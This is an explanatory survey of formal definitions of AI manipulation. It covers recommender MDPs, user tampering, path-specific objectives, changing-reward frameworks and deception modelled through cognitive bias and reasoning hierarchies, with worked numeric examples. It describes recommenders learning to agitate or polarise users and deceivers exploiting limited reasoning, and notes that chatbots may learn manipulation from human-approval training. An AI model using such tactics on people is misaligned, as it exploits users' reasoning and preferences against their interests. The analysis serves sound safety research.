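# Whether definitions of AI manipulation built for recommender systems can be applied to conversational language models

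## What a formal definition of manipulation contains, and how conversation differs from recommendation

Manipulation influences a person's beliefs, preferences or choices by exploiting limits or weaknesses in their reasoning. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence the person can assess, and with coercion, which leaves the person no acceptable alternative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, relies on a similar contrast between manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and persuasion, which can work through reasons they consciously evaluate.

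Researchers who want to detect manipulation by AI systems have tried to define it mathematically. Much of that work concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees. People now also spend a lot of time talking with language models, which can change someone's mind with an argument, flattery or a friendly manner. The equations for recommender systems include none of these, but they may still help, depending on what they do contain.

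### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly under uncertainty. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013) applied it to online shops. A state describes the situation at a given moment, which in the paper is the customer's last few purchases, typically three. An action is something the system can do, in this case recommend an item. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. For example, it gives the probability that a customer who has just bought a camera will buy a tripod if the site recommends one. The reward is a number assigned to the outcome, such as the shop's profit on the sale. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy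 with the highest expected reward over time.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore contain anything that matters about the past, and designers must decide what to include. *PrefRec* (2022), a later recommender, includes the user's age and gender in the state, along with changing quantities such as how often the user likes and retweets.

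A policy's horizon is how far into the future its rewards count. Designers often set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the system maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward now and r₂ the reward at the next step. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Shani and colleagues imagined a shop that can recommend a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of a sale, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. A shop that counts later sales may still recommend the camera, because camera owners come back for accessories.

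The same arithmetic can favor changing what users want. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), the reward is 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and 0 otherwise, and the goal is to maximize the expected number of acceptances per user. Suppose users accept item A with probability 0.6 on every visit, and seeing it doesn't change their tastes. They accept item B with probability only 0.4, but after seeing it they accept similar items with probability 0.9. Over one visit, A has the higher expected reward, 0.6 to 0.4. Over two visits, starting with B and continuing with similar items yields 1.3, compared with 1.2 for A, and over ten visits it yields 8.5, compared with 6. With endless visits and discounting, B yields more whenever γ exceeds 0.4. The reward is the same whether a recommendation serves an existing taste or creates a new one, which is why researchers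 worry about preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by the system's actions.

### The human model

The numbers 0.4 and 0.9 in that example are assumptions about people. Every formal treatment needs such assumptions. Its human model is the full set of explicit assumptions about how a person's beliefs, preferences and choices respond to what the system does.

Shani and colleagues used a very simple model of how recommendations affect purchases. They estimated from past sales how likely a customer was to buy each item with no recommendation. Recommending an item multiplies its probability by a constant α greater than 1, and the probabilities of all other items shrink by a factor β so that the total stays at 1. Say a customer would buy a novel with probability 0.5, a cookbook with 0.3 and an atlas with 0.2. If the site recommends the atlas and α is 1.5, the atlas rises to 0.3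 and the others fall to about 0.44 and 0.26. The model leaves out preferences, so it can represent a change in what someone buys but not a change in what they like. Shani and colleagues also had no live site on which to measure α, so they assumed the effect of a recommendation and tested how well their model predicted purchases.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model of the user's mind. It represents the user's preferences as a vector *u*, a list of numbers, and each item as another vector *x*. The item's value to the user is the product *u*ᵀ*x*, which is large when the item's features match the user's tastes. Because *u* is not observed, Carroll and colleagues inferred it from clicks. To do this, they assumed that they knew the rule by which preferences produce choices, and trained a neural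 network to predict how the preferences would change next.

Human models also differ in how rational they assume people are. Classical economics assumed a person who uses all available information and calculates without error. Herbert Simon proposed replacing this person with one whose information and computing capacity match those of real organisms, in a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Bounded rationality, in this sense, is reasoning under limits of time, memory, attention or depth, and it includes the systematic errors that psychologists call biases.

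The choice between the two figures matters a great deal for manipulation, because a model can show influence that exploits a weakness only if it includes that weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon speaks of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. A perfect reasoner treats the two phrases as the same fact, so in a model that assumes perfect reasoning, the surgeon's choice of words has exactly zero effect.

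### What the definition has to specify

A formal definition of manipulation needs a human state that the system might influence, a set of actions open to the system, and a human model connecting the two. It also needs a baseline for judging the influence, since people's opinions and tastes change even without the system. In Shani and colleagues' shop, the baseline is the purchase the customer would have made with no recommendation. Once specified, these parts measure how far the system moved the person, but they don't establish whether the movement was manipulation. For that, the definition needs a mark, a feature that separates manipulation from acceptable influence.

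Philosophers have proposed several defining features of manipulation, and each has run into counterexamples. One proposal is that manipulation is hidden, but nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing. Another is that manipulation bypasses reason, but graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs work on feeling more than argument, and few people would call them manipulative. Manipulation includes both trickery and peer pressure, so a definition based on only one of them is too narrow. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists.

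*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) says a language system manipulates a person when the person's response benefits the system and at least one of three things caused that response: the system bypassed the person's deliberation, induced a faulty mental state, or pressured the person by attaching a penalty to refusal. A response "benefits" the system if it raises the system's reward or lowers its training loss, so the definition doesn't require intent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the definition may be too broad, since it includes jokes and novels with plot twists, but they preferred to flag too much rather than too little. The benefit clause is easy to express in a Markov decision process (MDP), but "bypassed deliberation" is harder because it first requires a model of the human in which deliberation can either occur or fail to occur.

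In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) objected that a definition satisfied by any one of several criteria inherits the false positives of each, and that a remedy for one kind of manipulation, such as a disclaimer against hidden influence, may do nothing about another. He instead defines manipulation by indifference, meaning that the influence aims at an effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means. One advantage of this definition is that it applies to software without any claim about what the software intends. But it also seems to classify as manipulative nearly every feed that selects posts purely to hold attention, even when its users are content.

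### Four axes

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the space of possible definitions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without choosing a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for engagement may get more reward by making its users more predictable. Researchers can look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that trace the paths from a system's decisions to its reward. A system that has an incentive may still never act on it if it has too little data or training.

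Intent concerns whether the system behaves as if it were planning. If a recommender tries a harmful tactic once during random exploration and never returns to it, the behaviour was an accident, even though the incentive existed. A recommender that switches tactics whenever the old one stops influencing its users looks much more like a planner. One formal proposal the paper reviews treats an action as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and none of them had a higher expected utility under the agent's own world model and utility function. Testing this requires access to the world model, which is implicit and hard to read in a language model.

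Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Recommendations are part of daily life, but most users could not explain why a given video appeared. Asking users whether they are aware of the influence is an unreliable test, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself can prompt a yes. Carroll and colleagues thought covertness was likely a prerequisite for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they do not. The example of the nagging teenager is also a difficulty for this view.

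The paper uses the organ donor form as a hard case for judging harm. Changing the default option greatly changes how many people register, more through inertia than thought, yet many would call the result beneficial. One definition the paper discusses counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, which again requires a baseline for comparison. The person's earlier self is not a suitable baseline, because a news recommender that keeps its readers informed also changes them.

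Of the four, incentives are the easiest to express in an MDP, which already specifies states, transitions and rewards. Assessing harm requires a baseline and a judgement of value, covertness requires a model of what the person understands, and intent requires examining the system's internal workings.

### A feed beside a chatbot

The 2023 paper reported little measurement of manipulation by language models. It described work on the incentives and intent of these models as preliminary as of late 2023, and said nobody had yet applied causal influence diagrams to them. It said more about how manipulation might arise. A model might imitate manipulative passages in its training text, find manipulation useful for some other goal, as in the negotiation game Diplomacy, or learn it in training on human feedback.

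That last kind of training supplies the chatbot's counterpart to clicks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge and fluency. They then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, the developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and further training adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. The reward is thus a learned estimate of human approval, and a model might also get a high reward by manipulative means.

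| Part | Feed recommender | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Tastes, inferred from clicks | Beliefs, tastes and trust, which users reveal partly and in words |
| Actions | Items from a finite catalogue | Any message the model can compose |
| Human model | A rule for choosing among displayed items | A rule for how people interpret, weigh and answer what they read |
| Reward | Engagement or purchases by the user | Largely a learned estimate of human approval |
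| Baseline | A random or chronological feed, or no feed | No conversation, a search engine, a human adviser, a plainer answer |

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) notes that recommenders optimise for each user individually, while language models mostly optimise for all users collectively, though work on personalising them is under way. The equations for a recommender describe a system that steers one person's state over many visits. A chatbot trained on the pooled approval of many users may instead learn habits that work on people in general, such as sounding authoritative, even though its training objective doesn't include any particular person's state. An analysis limited to the steering of individuals would miss these habits.

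Choosing a baseline is already difficult for feeds. Carroll and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the absence of a recommender means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Chatbots add another difficulty because users often want to be influenced. Someone who asks whether a rash needs a doctor wants the answer to change their belief, so if the baseline is what they would have believed without an answer, a correct answer counts as a large effect.

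The criterion that separates manipulation from legitimate influence changes most, though. A feed influences people mainly through what it shows and leaves out, and it rarely gives reasons. A chatbot gives reasons constantly, so it can use them both to persuade legitimately and to manipulate, sometimes in the same paragraph. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, draws the line at influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason. By including "deliberately", it brings back the requirement of intent that Kenton and colleagues had left out. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

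Klenk's example shows why the wording of a message may not be enough to tell whether it is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and he doubts that anyone could reliably tell which without knowing the motive or the origin of the remark. If he is right, a definition for dialogue has to consider what the two parties said before the message, and possibly the process that produced it, as well as its wording.

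## Manipulation as influence on a user's preferences

A feed mostly selects posts that other people wrote, so researchers studying manipulation by recommender systems had little need to interpret wording. They asked instead whether a system can earn more reward by changing what its users want. The four main formal treatments differ on which changes count against the system, even in a very small example.

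### The calm user and the agitated user

Suppose a feed shows a user one post at a time, either ordinary or inflammatory, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. A calm user clicks ordinary posts with probability 0.5 and inflammatory posts with probability 0.3. Seeing one inflammatory post makes the user permanently agitated, whether or not they click it. An agitated user clicks inflammatory posts with probability 0.8 and still clicks ordinary posts with probability 0.5.

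Over one step, the ordinary post gets more expected clicks, 0.5 against 0.3. Over two steps, a policy of always showing inflammatory posts is slightly ahead, with 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 expected clicks against 1.0. Over ten steps, it gets 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5 against 5.0. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over ten steps would therefore learn to agitate people. The click total is not enough to decide whether this is manipulation, because the agitated user does click more and may be happy with the feed.

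### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied recommenders that learn a policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. To find out where such a system might gain from changing its users, they drew the recommendation problem as a causal influence diagram. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and structural nodes for everything else that can vary. An arrow means that one node affects another, except that an arrow into a decision node marks information available to the system when it makes that decision.

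Kasirzadeh and Evans argued that a diagram of a feed needs a hidden variable, θ (theta), as well as the recommendations A, the rewards R and the recorded state S, such as recent clicks. The hidden variable represents whatever the record fails to capture about the user. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, might both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably for the contents of θ. Each recommendation can change θ, which affects what the user does next.

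A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. In the path A₀ → θ₁ → S₂ → R₁, for example, the first recommendation changes the user, who then behaves differently, which changes the reward. Designers want the system to use the path A₀ → S₁ → R₀, which avoids θ, because it amounts to recommending something the user already likes. A control incentive over θ means only that the system's influence on θ could affect its reward. If some achievable change in θ would also raise the expected reward, the system has an instrumental goal of bringing about that change.

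Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions. User tampering is *learnable* for a system that has an instrumental goal to affect θ at any step. The system *exploits* user tampering if π(s) ≠ π′(s) for some state s, where π is the policy the system learned and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

In the example, θ is the user's mood. Over ten steps, agitating the user raises expected clicks, so tampering is learnable. If posts had no effect on mood, the same training would produce a policy that always shows a calm user ordinary posts, because they have higher expected clicks at every step (0.5 versus 0.3). The actual policy starts with an inflammatory post, so it exploits user tampering. A recommender trained over a single step would show the ordinary post whether or not posts affected mood, so it would not meet the definition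 of exploiting user tampering.

The comparison with π′ flags any policy that takes preference change into account, including one that treats the user well. Clickbait may win a click now but reduce the user's trust and lead to fewer clicks later. A recommender that withholds clickbait for this reason would show it if trust never changed. Its policy therefore differs from π′, so on a literal reading, withholding clickbait also counts as exploiting user tampering.

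Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed to test whether a recommender would learn to tamper with users by itself. The feed recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources. Posts from the opposing side raised the user's probability of clicking on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 0.75. This greatly simplified an effect reported in social media research. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

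With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, when they had moved further left, it showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, and showed them content that matched their original tastes. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were absent from training.

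The tampering earned the system little extra reward. A crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stayed with the most successful source earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation effect into the simulation, so the result is evidence of what a learning system will do with such an effect, not of how strong the effect is in real audiences.

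They also argued that remedies for reward tampering, a better-known problem in which a system interferes with its own reward function, would not work here. A feed's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the user is part of the environment, so the system tampers with the transition function instead. Several of the remedies assume that the hidden variable, here the user's preferences, has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't satisfy that assumption, because clicks are useful to it only insofar as they reflect what the user likes.

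### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the system as if the path through the user's preferences did not exist. They divide the state into a robust part and a delicate part. Part of the state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. Another is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a system to move on purpose.

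Their definition of a control incentive, which comes from earlier work by Everitt and others, is more exact than the description in terms of paths. Let U be the total reward, and let Z(a) be the value that Z would take if the system chose action a. The system has a control incentive over Z if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with Z set to Z(a)] ≠ E[U].

The system has an incentive to influence Z if setting Z separately from everything else could change its reward. For a single decision, a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through Z to a reward.

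To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues replace the ordinary objective with a path-specific one. The system chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of

U(π, a, Z(ā)),

where π is the policy it expects to follow later and ā is a default action. The action a affects the robust state as usual, but Z develops as it would have done under the default. A designer can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a trusted policy, by writing down a rule for how Z normally changes, or simply by holding Z at its current value. Putting in the Z that the system's own policy would produce restores the ordinary objective, along with the incentive.

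Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the agent's calculation holds it fixed, pushing appears not to clear the path, so the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it adapts to changes in the delicate state even though it has no incentive to cause them.

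If the calm user's mood is held fixed, ten inflammatory posts yield 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks and ten ordinary posts yield 5.0, so the system shows ordinary posts. The choice of default doesn't affect this result, because the current post can't alter the course the calculation assumes for the user's mood, and the two options therefore differ only in the current click. If a news event agitates the user, the system shows inflammatory posts, which then yield 0.8 clicks each compared with 0.5 for ordinary posts, just as the agent takes the short way once the path is clear.

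A system with no incentive to change Z can still change it by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, stability, which means that accidental changes to Z are unlikely to do harm. The mood in the example is not stable. Learning systems often explore by trying random actions. If this one picks a post at random one time in ten, it shows a calm user an inflammatory post on 5% of steps. Within ten steps, about 40% of users (1 − 0.95¹⁰) become agitated, and from then on, showing them inflammatory posts maximizes the path-specific objective.

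Farquhar and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a simulated feed with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Treating preferences as delicate slowed but did not stop their drift, without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Proving that a state is stable remains an open problem, although a single bad outcome is enough to show that it is unstable.

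Experiments alone can't measure the path-specific effect over more than one step, because experimenters can't make a post affect everything about a user except their mood. To estimate the effect, designers need a simulator of the user or further assumptions.

### Preference shifts and their natural course

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues tried to build such a simulator from records that platforms already keep. As before, an item *x* is worth *u*ᵀ*x* to a user with preferences *u*. At each step the recommender offers a slate, or list of items, and the user picks one. The logit choice model gives the probability of each pick:

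P(*x* | slate, *u*) = exp(β*x*ᵀ*u*) / Σ exp(β*y*ᵀ*u*), with the sum taken over every item *y* on the slate.

The number β measures how consistently users choose what they value. If a slate holds two items that a user values at 1 and 0, the user picks the better one with probability 0.5 when β = 0, 0.73 when β = 1, and 0.98 when β = 4.

Carroll and colleagues' neural network takes a user's history of slates and clicks and produces a probability distribution over *u* at the next step. The choice model turns this into a prediction:

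P(next pick | history, next slate) = Σ P(next pick | *u*, next slate) × P(*u* | history), where the sum is over possible values of *u*.

Training compares the prediction with the user's actual pick and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The network thus learns how preferences change, although nobody observes the preferences themselves. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program draws a slate from it, simulates a pick, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected course of the user's preferences.

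The crudest standard for deciding which changes should cause concern is the user's initial preferences *u*₀, but it penalises changes that people would have made anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe someone who develops an interest in politics unprompted; a system tied to an old model of their tastes would serve them poorly. However, Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, rewarded a recommender for keeping current preferences close to *u*₀. In their model, each item pulls the user's preferences toward it if the user likes it and pushes them away if not. With a large step size of 1, an affinity of 0.5 for an item rises to 0.76 after one showing and 0.98 after three. A recommender can therefore satisfy almost anyone by repeating something they mildly like, and Dean and Morgenstern found it more interesting to ask when a varied selection could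 leave tastes roughly unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues wanted to allow for ordinary change. Ideally, they suggested, a natural preference shift is one that would occur if the user could see and process all the available content. Since no such user exists, they approximated it with the preferences a person would develop under a random recommender. They then measured the distance between the preferences that a policy π induces and the "safe" preferences as

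D = Σ E[*x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ − *x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where *x*ₜ is the item that the user picks under π. The distance is large when people value what the recommender gives them much more than they would have done with safe preferences. For training, they added two terms to the usual objective:

Σ E[*x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ + ν₁*x*ₜᵀ*u*₀ + ν₂*x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜʳᵃⁿᵈ].

The recommender now has to choose items that would also have pleased the user under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much these two sets of preferences count.

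They tested the method on simulated users, because estimates of real people's preferences cannot be checked. Preferences were represented as directions on a circle, and most users began near 130°. Users with preferences near 80° chose more consistently than those near 130°, and users near 270° chose most consistently, so a recommender could score higher by moving users to 270°. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. From 10,000 recorded histories of ten steps each, the network learned to estimate preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of change. The table gives the total value of the items chosen over a session, measured against three sets of preferences.

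| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences toward one point on the circle, and what it gave them would have had no value under their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalised recommender scored well in the last two columns partly because its training directly rewarded those quantities. Its drop in engagement of about 30%, to slightly below the short-sighted recommender's level, is more informative.

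The random baseline has a weakness in the case of the calm user, because a random feed also changes the user's mood. If the value of a post is its click probability, the inflammatory policy has a distance of 7.5 − 3.0 = 4.5 when measured against the user's initial mood. But a random feed shows an inflammatory post half the time, so the user is still calm at the second step with probability only 0.5 and at the third with probability 0.25. Under this "natural" course of moods, ten inflammatory posts are worth about 7.0 clicks, so the distance shrinks to 0.5.

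With equal weights, as in the experiment, the penalised objective is 7.5 + 3.0 + 7.0 = 17.5 for the inflammatory policy and 15.0 for the ordinary one, so the penalised recommender would still agitate its users. If the baseline feed contained no inflammatory posts, the inflammatory policy's total would drop to 13.5 and the ordinary policy would score higher. The result depends on which baseline feed the designer chooses.

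### Rewards that change with the person

A penalty for shifting preferences leaves open whose judgement should prevail when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) represent this disagreement in the decision process itself. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩. S and A are the usual states and actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states θ a person might be in, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and next cognitive state, so an action can change both. R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward for an event as judged by a person in cognitive state θ.

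The same event can now have several rewards, depending on θ. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ that the person could reach. The example of the user who can be calm or agitated is ambiguous in this way, because showing only ordinary posts is best by the calm self's preferences and showing inflammatory posts is best by the agitated self's. To train a system, a designer has to choose an objective that specifies which self's preferences to use when evaluating each step.

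Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table shows each one applied to the ten-step example, where R(θ) is the reward at a step as judged from θ. Several objectives need an inaction policy to represent the system's absence, and in this example that policy is a feed of ordinary posts.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Ordinary policy | Inflammatory policy |
|---|---|---|---|
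| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ), each step judged by the self of that moment | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Final reward | Σ R(θₙ), every step judged by the last self | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀), every step judged by the first self | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ R(θ), averaged over the selves that inaction would produce at each step | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ), among policies that leave the course of θ as it would be under inaction | 5.0 | Ruled out |
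| Myopic reward | R(θₜ) for the current step only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ) for one θ that the designer selects | 5.0 | 3.0 if calm, 8.0 if agitated |
| ParetoUD | No total; the policy must suit every self at least as well as inaction, and no other such policy may improve on it | Allowed | Ruled out |

Recommenders trained on clicks are closest to the first objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Final reward is even more dangerous. Even with one step left, the inflammatory post scores 0.8 against 0.5 for the alternative, because the user judges it after becoming agitated. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard training of chatbots on human ratings to final reward.

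The objectives that protect the calm user also have faults. Initial reward permanently shows inflammatory posts to a user who arrives agitated, even in a version of the example where they could calm down. It can also change people so that they no longer have the preferences it serves. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that honours the ambition turns him into someone who hates being a poet. ParetoUD allows only policies that leave no self worse off than inaction would, but in many problems, including this one, inaction is the only policy that qualifies.

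Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the person if the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … differ from those under the inaction policy. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. They proved that real-time reward creates this incentive in a class of problems that includes the example. In these problems, a particular action moves the person irreversibly from their initial cognitive state to another. If some policy earns more per step on average after the move than any policy could earn without it, then every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough. In the example, the averages are 0.8 and 0.5, and two steps are long enough.

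Shortening the horizon to one step makes the example harmless, but it also rewards the recommender for showing clickbait, because the loss of trust that follows isn't counted. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

Two more examples show a limit shared by all of these objectives. Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana, slumped on the couch, wants no nudges from her AI trainer, but if it nudges her, she will feel energetic and be glad it did. Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases the same states, actions, transitions and rewards. Many people would condemn the first system and approve of the second, but no rule based on the mathematics alone can treat them differently. The example of the agitated user has the same problem, because every number would stay the same if the inflammatory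 posts were chess lessons and the agitation were a lasting love of chess.

### What the formalisms assume

All four treatments compare actions, so they work best when someone can list the actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their recommender three sources to choose from, Carroll and colleagues in 2022 gave theirs six kinds of slate, and the examples from 2024 have two or three actions each. Exploitation of user tampering also depends on whether two policies choose the same action in the same state. That is easy to check with three sources, but much harder when the action is a paragraph with countless possible wordings.

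They also assume that the state can be divided into separate parts. Tampering requires a θ distinct from the record of clicks, the 2024 framework requires separating the person's mind from the outside world, and path-specific objectives require a Z whose incoming arrows a designer can cut without changing the other arrows. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide a real situation this way, and that deciding what counts as delicate is partly an ethical choice. A commuter who reads that a bridge has closed may form a new belief, get into a bad mood and change route, all from the same message. To treat only the mood as delicate, a designer must determine how much of the route change is due to the mood and how much to the news.

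Finally, someone has to infer users' preferences from their behaviour. The 2022 method depends most on this step, because it needs the right choice model to interpret a click. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model predicted new choices less well, which would give designers some warning. Even with the right model, their learned simulator was least reliable for the recommender that most needed checking, the unpenalised long-horizon one trained inside it. The simulator estimated that recommender's combined score across the three sets of preferences at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. Dean and Morgenstern also point out that showing someone an item to learn their tastes changes those tastes.

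Kasirzadeh and Evans do not need such estimates, because their definitions refer to the system's policy and to causal links. In the 2024 framework, Carroll and colleagues assume that the person's reward functions are known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict between selves remains even with perfect information. None of the four definitions requires the user to make a mistake. The inflammatory policy would still get 7.5 clicks if the agitated user weighed every post without error.

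## Manipulation as exploitation of limited reasoning

A second group of definitions requires the person to make a mistake. Under these definitions, influence is manipulative when it works on someone whose reasoning is limited but would fail on a better reasoner. Such a definition therefore has to specify what the better reasoner would have done.

Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, built an early example on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge chances. People in their model give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In their worked example, a 1% chance feels like about 6% and a 99% chance like about 91%. A person chooses between two actions with true expected rewards of 2.3 and 2.5, but the bias makes them value these at 2.07 and 1.86. The worse action therefore looks better, and choosing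 it lowers their expected reward by 0.2. A planner who knows the bias can arrange the rewards to exploit it. Wu and colleagues applied the method to police patrol hours, to mislead opportunistic criminals.

### One level deeper

People also differ in how far they can think about each other's thinking. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of deception on this difference. In its cognitive hierarchy, an agent at level −1 has no model of other agents and reacts to what they do. An agent at level 0 assumes that others are at level −1 and infers what they want from their behaviour. An agent at level 1 assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict how its own actions will change their beliefs. In general, an agent at level *k* models others as level *k* − 1 and cannot correctly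 model anyone who reasons more deeply than itself.

The agents are otherwise competent. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The victim goes wrong because its hypotheses don't include an opponent who takes the victim's beliefs into account when planning.

Suppose a deceiver at level *k* faces a victim at level *k* − 1. For Alon and colleagues, the deceiver's policy is deceptive if it earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy, if for some of the interaction it makes the victim consider a false account of the deceiver at least as probable as the true one, and if the false belief leads the victim to act in the deceiver's favour. They measure the cost to the victim as regret:

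Reg = E[u(a, v), with v chosen at level *k* − 1] − E[u(a, v), with v chosen at level *k* + 1].

Here u is the victim's payoff, a is the deceiver's action and v is the victim's action. The second term is what a reasoner one level above the deceiver would have earned in the victim's place. Regret is negative when the victim earns less than that reasoner would have.

A small game from the same paper, slightly simplified here, illustrates the formula with numbers. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random, and only the insider knows which one. In each of 12 rounds, the insider plays top or bottom and the guesser plays left, middle or right. They see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end. The table shows what the insider wins from the guesser in each round.

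| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, insider plays top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, insider plays bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, insider plays top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, insider plays bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level −1 insider assumes the guesser moves at random. In game 1 it expects a payoff of 2 from top and 2/3 from bottom, so it plays top. In game 2 bottom has the higher expected payoff, so it plays bottom. A level 0 guesser knows this and takes bottom as a sign of game 2, where left is the safe reply.

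A level 1 insider in game 1 therefore plays bottom. The guesser concludes that it is in game 2, plays left and loses 4. A level 2 guesser would expect the bluff, infer game 1 and play right, which wins 2. The regret is −4 − 2 = −6.

The false belief accounts for only 4 of those 6 points. A guesser that knew it was in game 1 and played safe would choose middle and break even. The other 2 points are what it could have won by exploiting the bluffer in return, so this benchmark can overstate the harm. The victim also can't calculate the regret, because it can't reason at level *k* + 1. Alon and colleagues suggest that it use the reward it received minus the reward it expected, which here is −4 − 0 = −4. The hierarchy also has no highest level. A level 3 insider would play top against the guesser that has learned to play right, and win 2.

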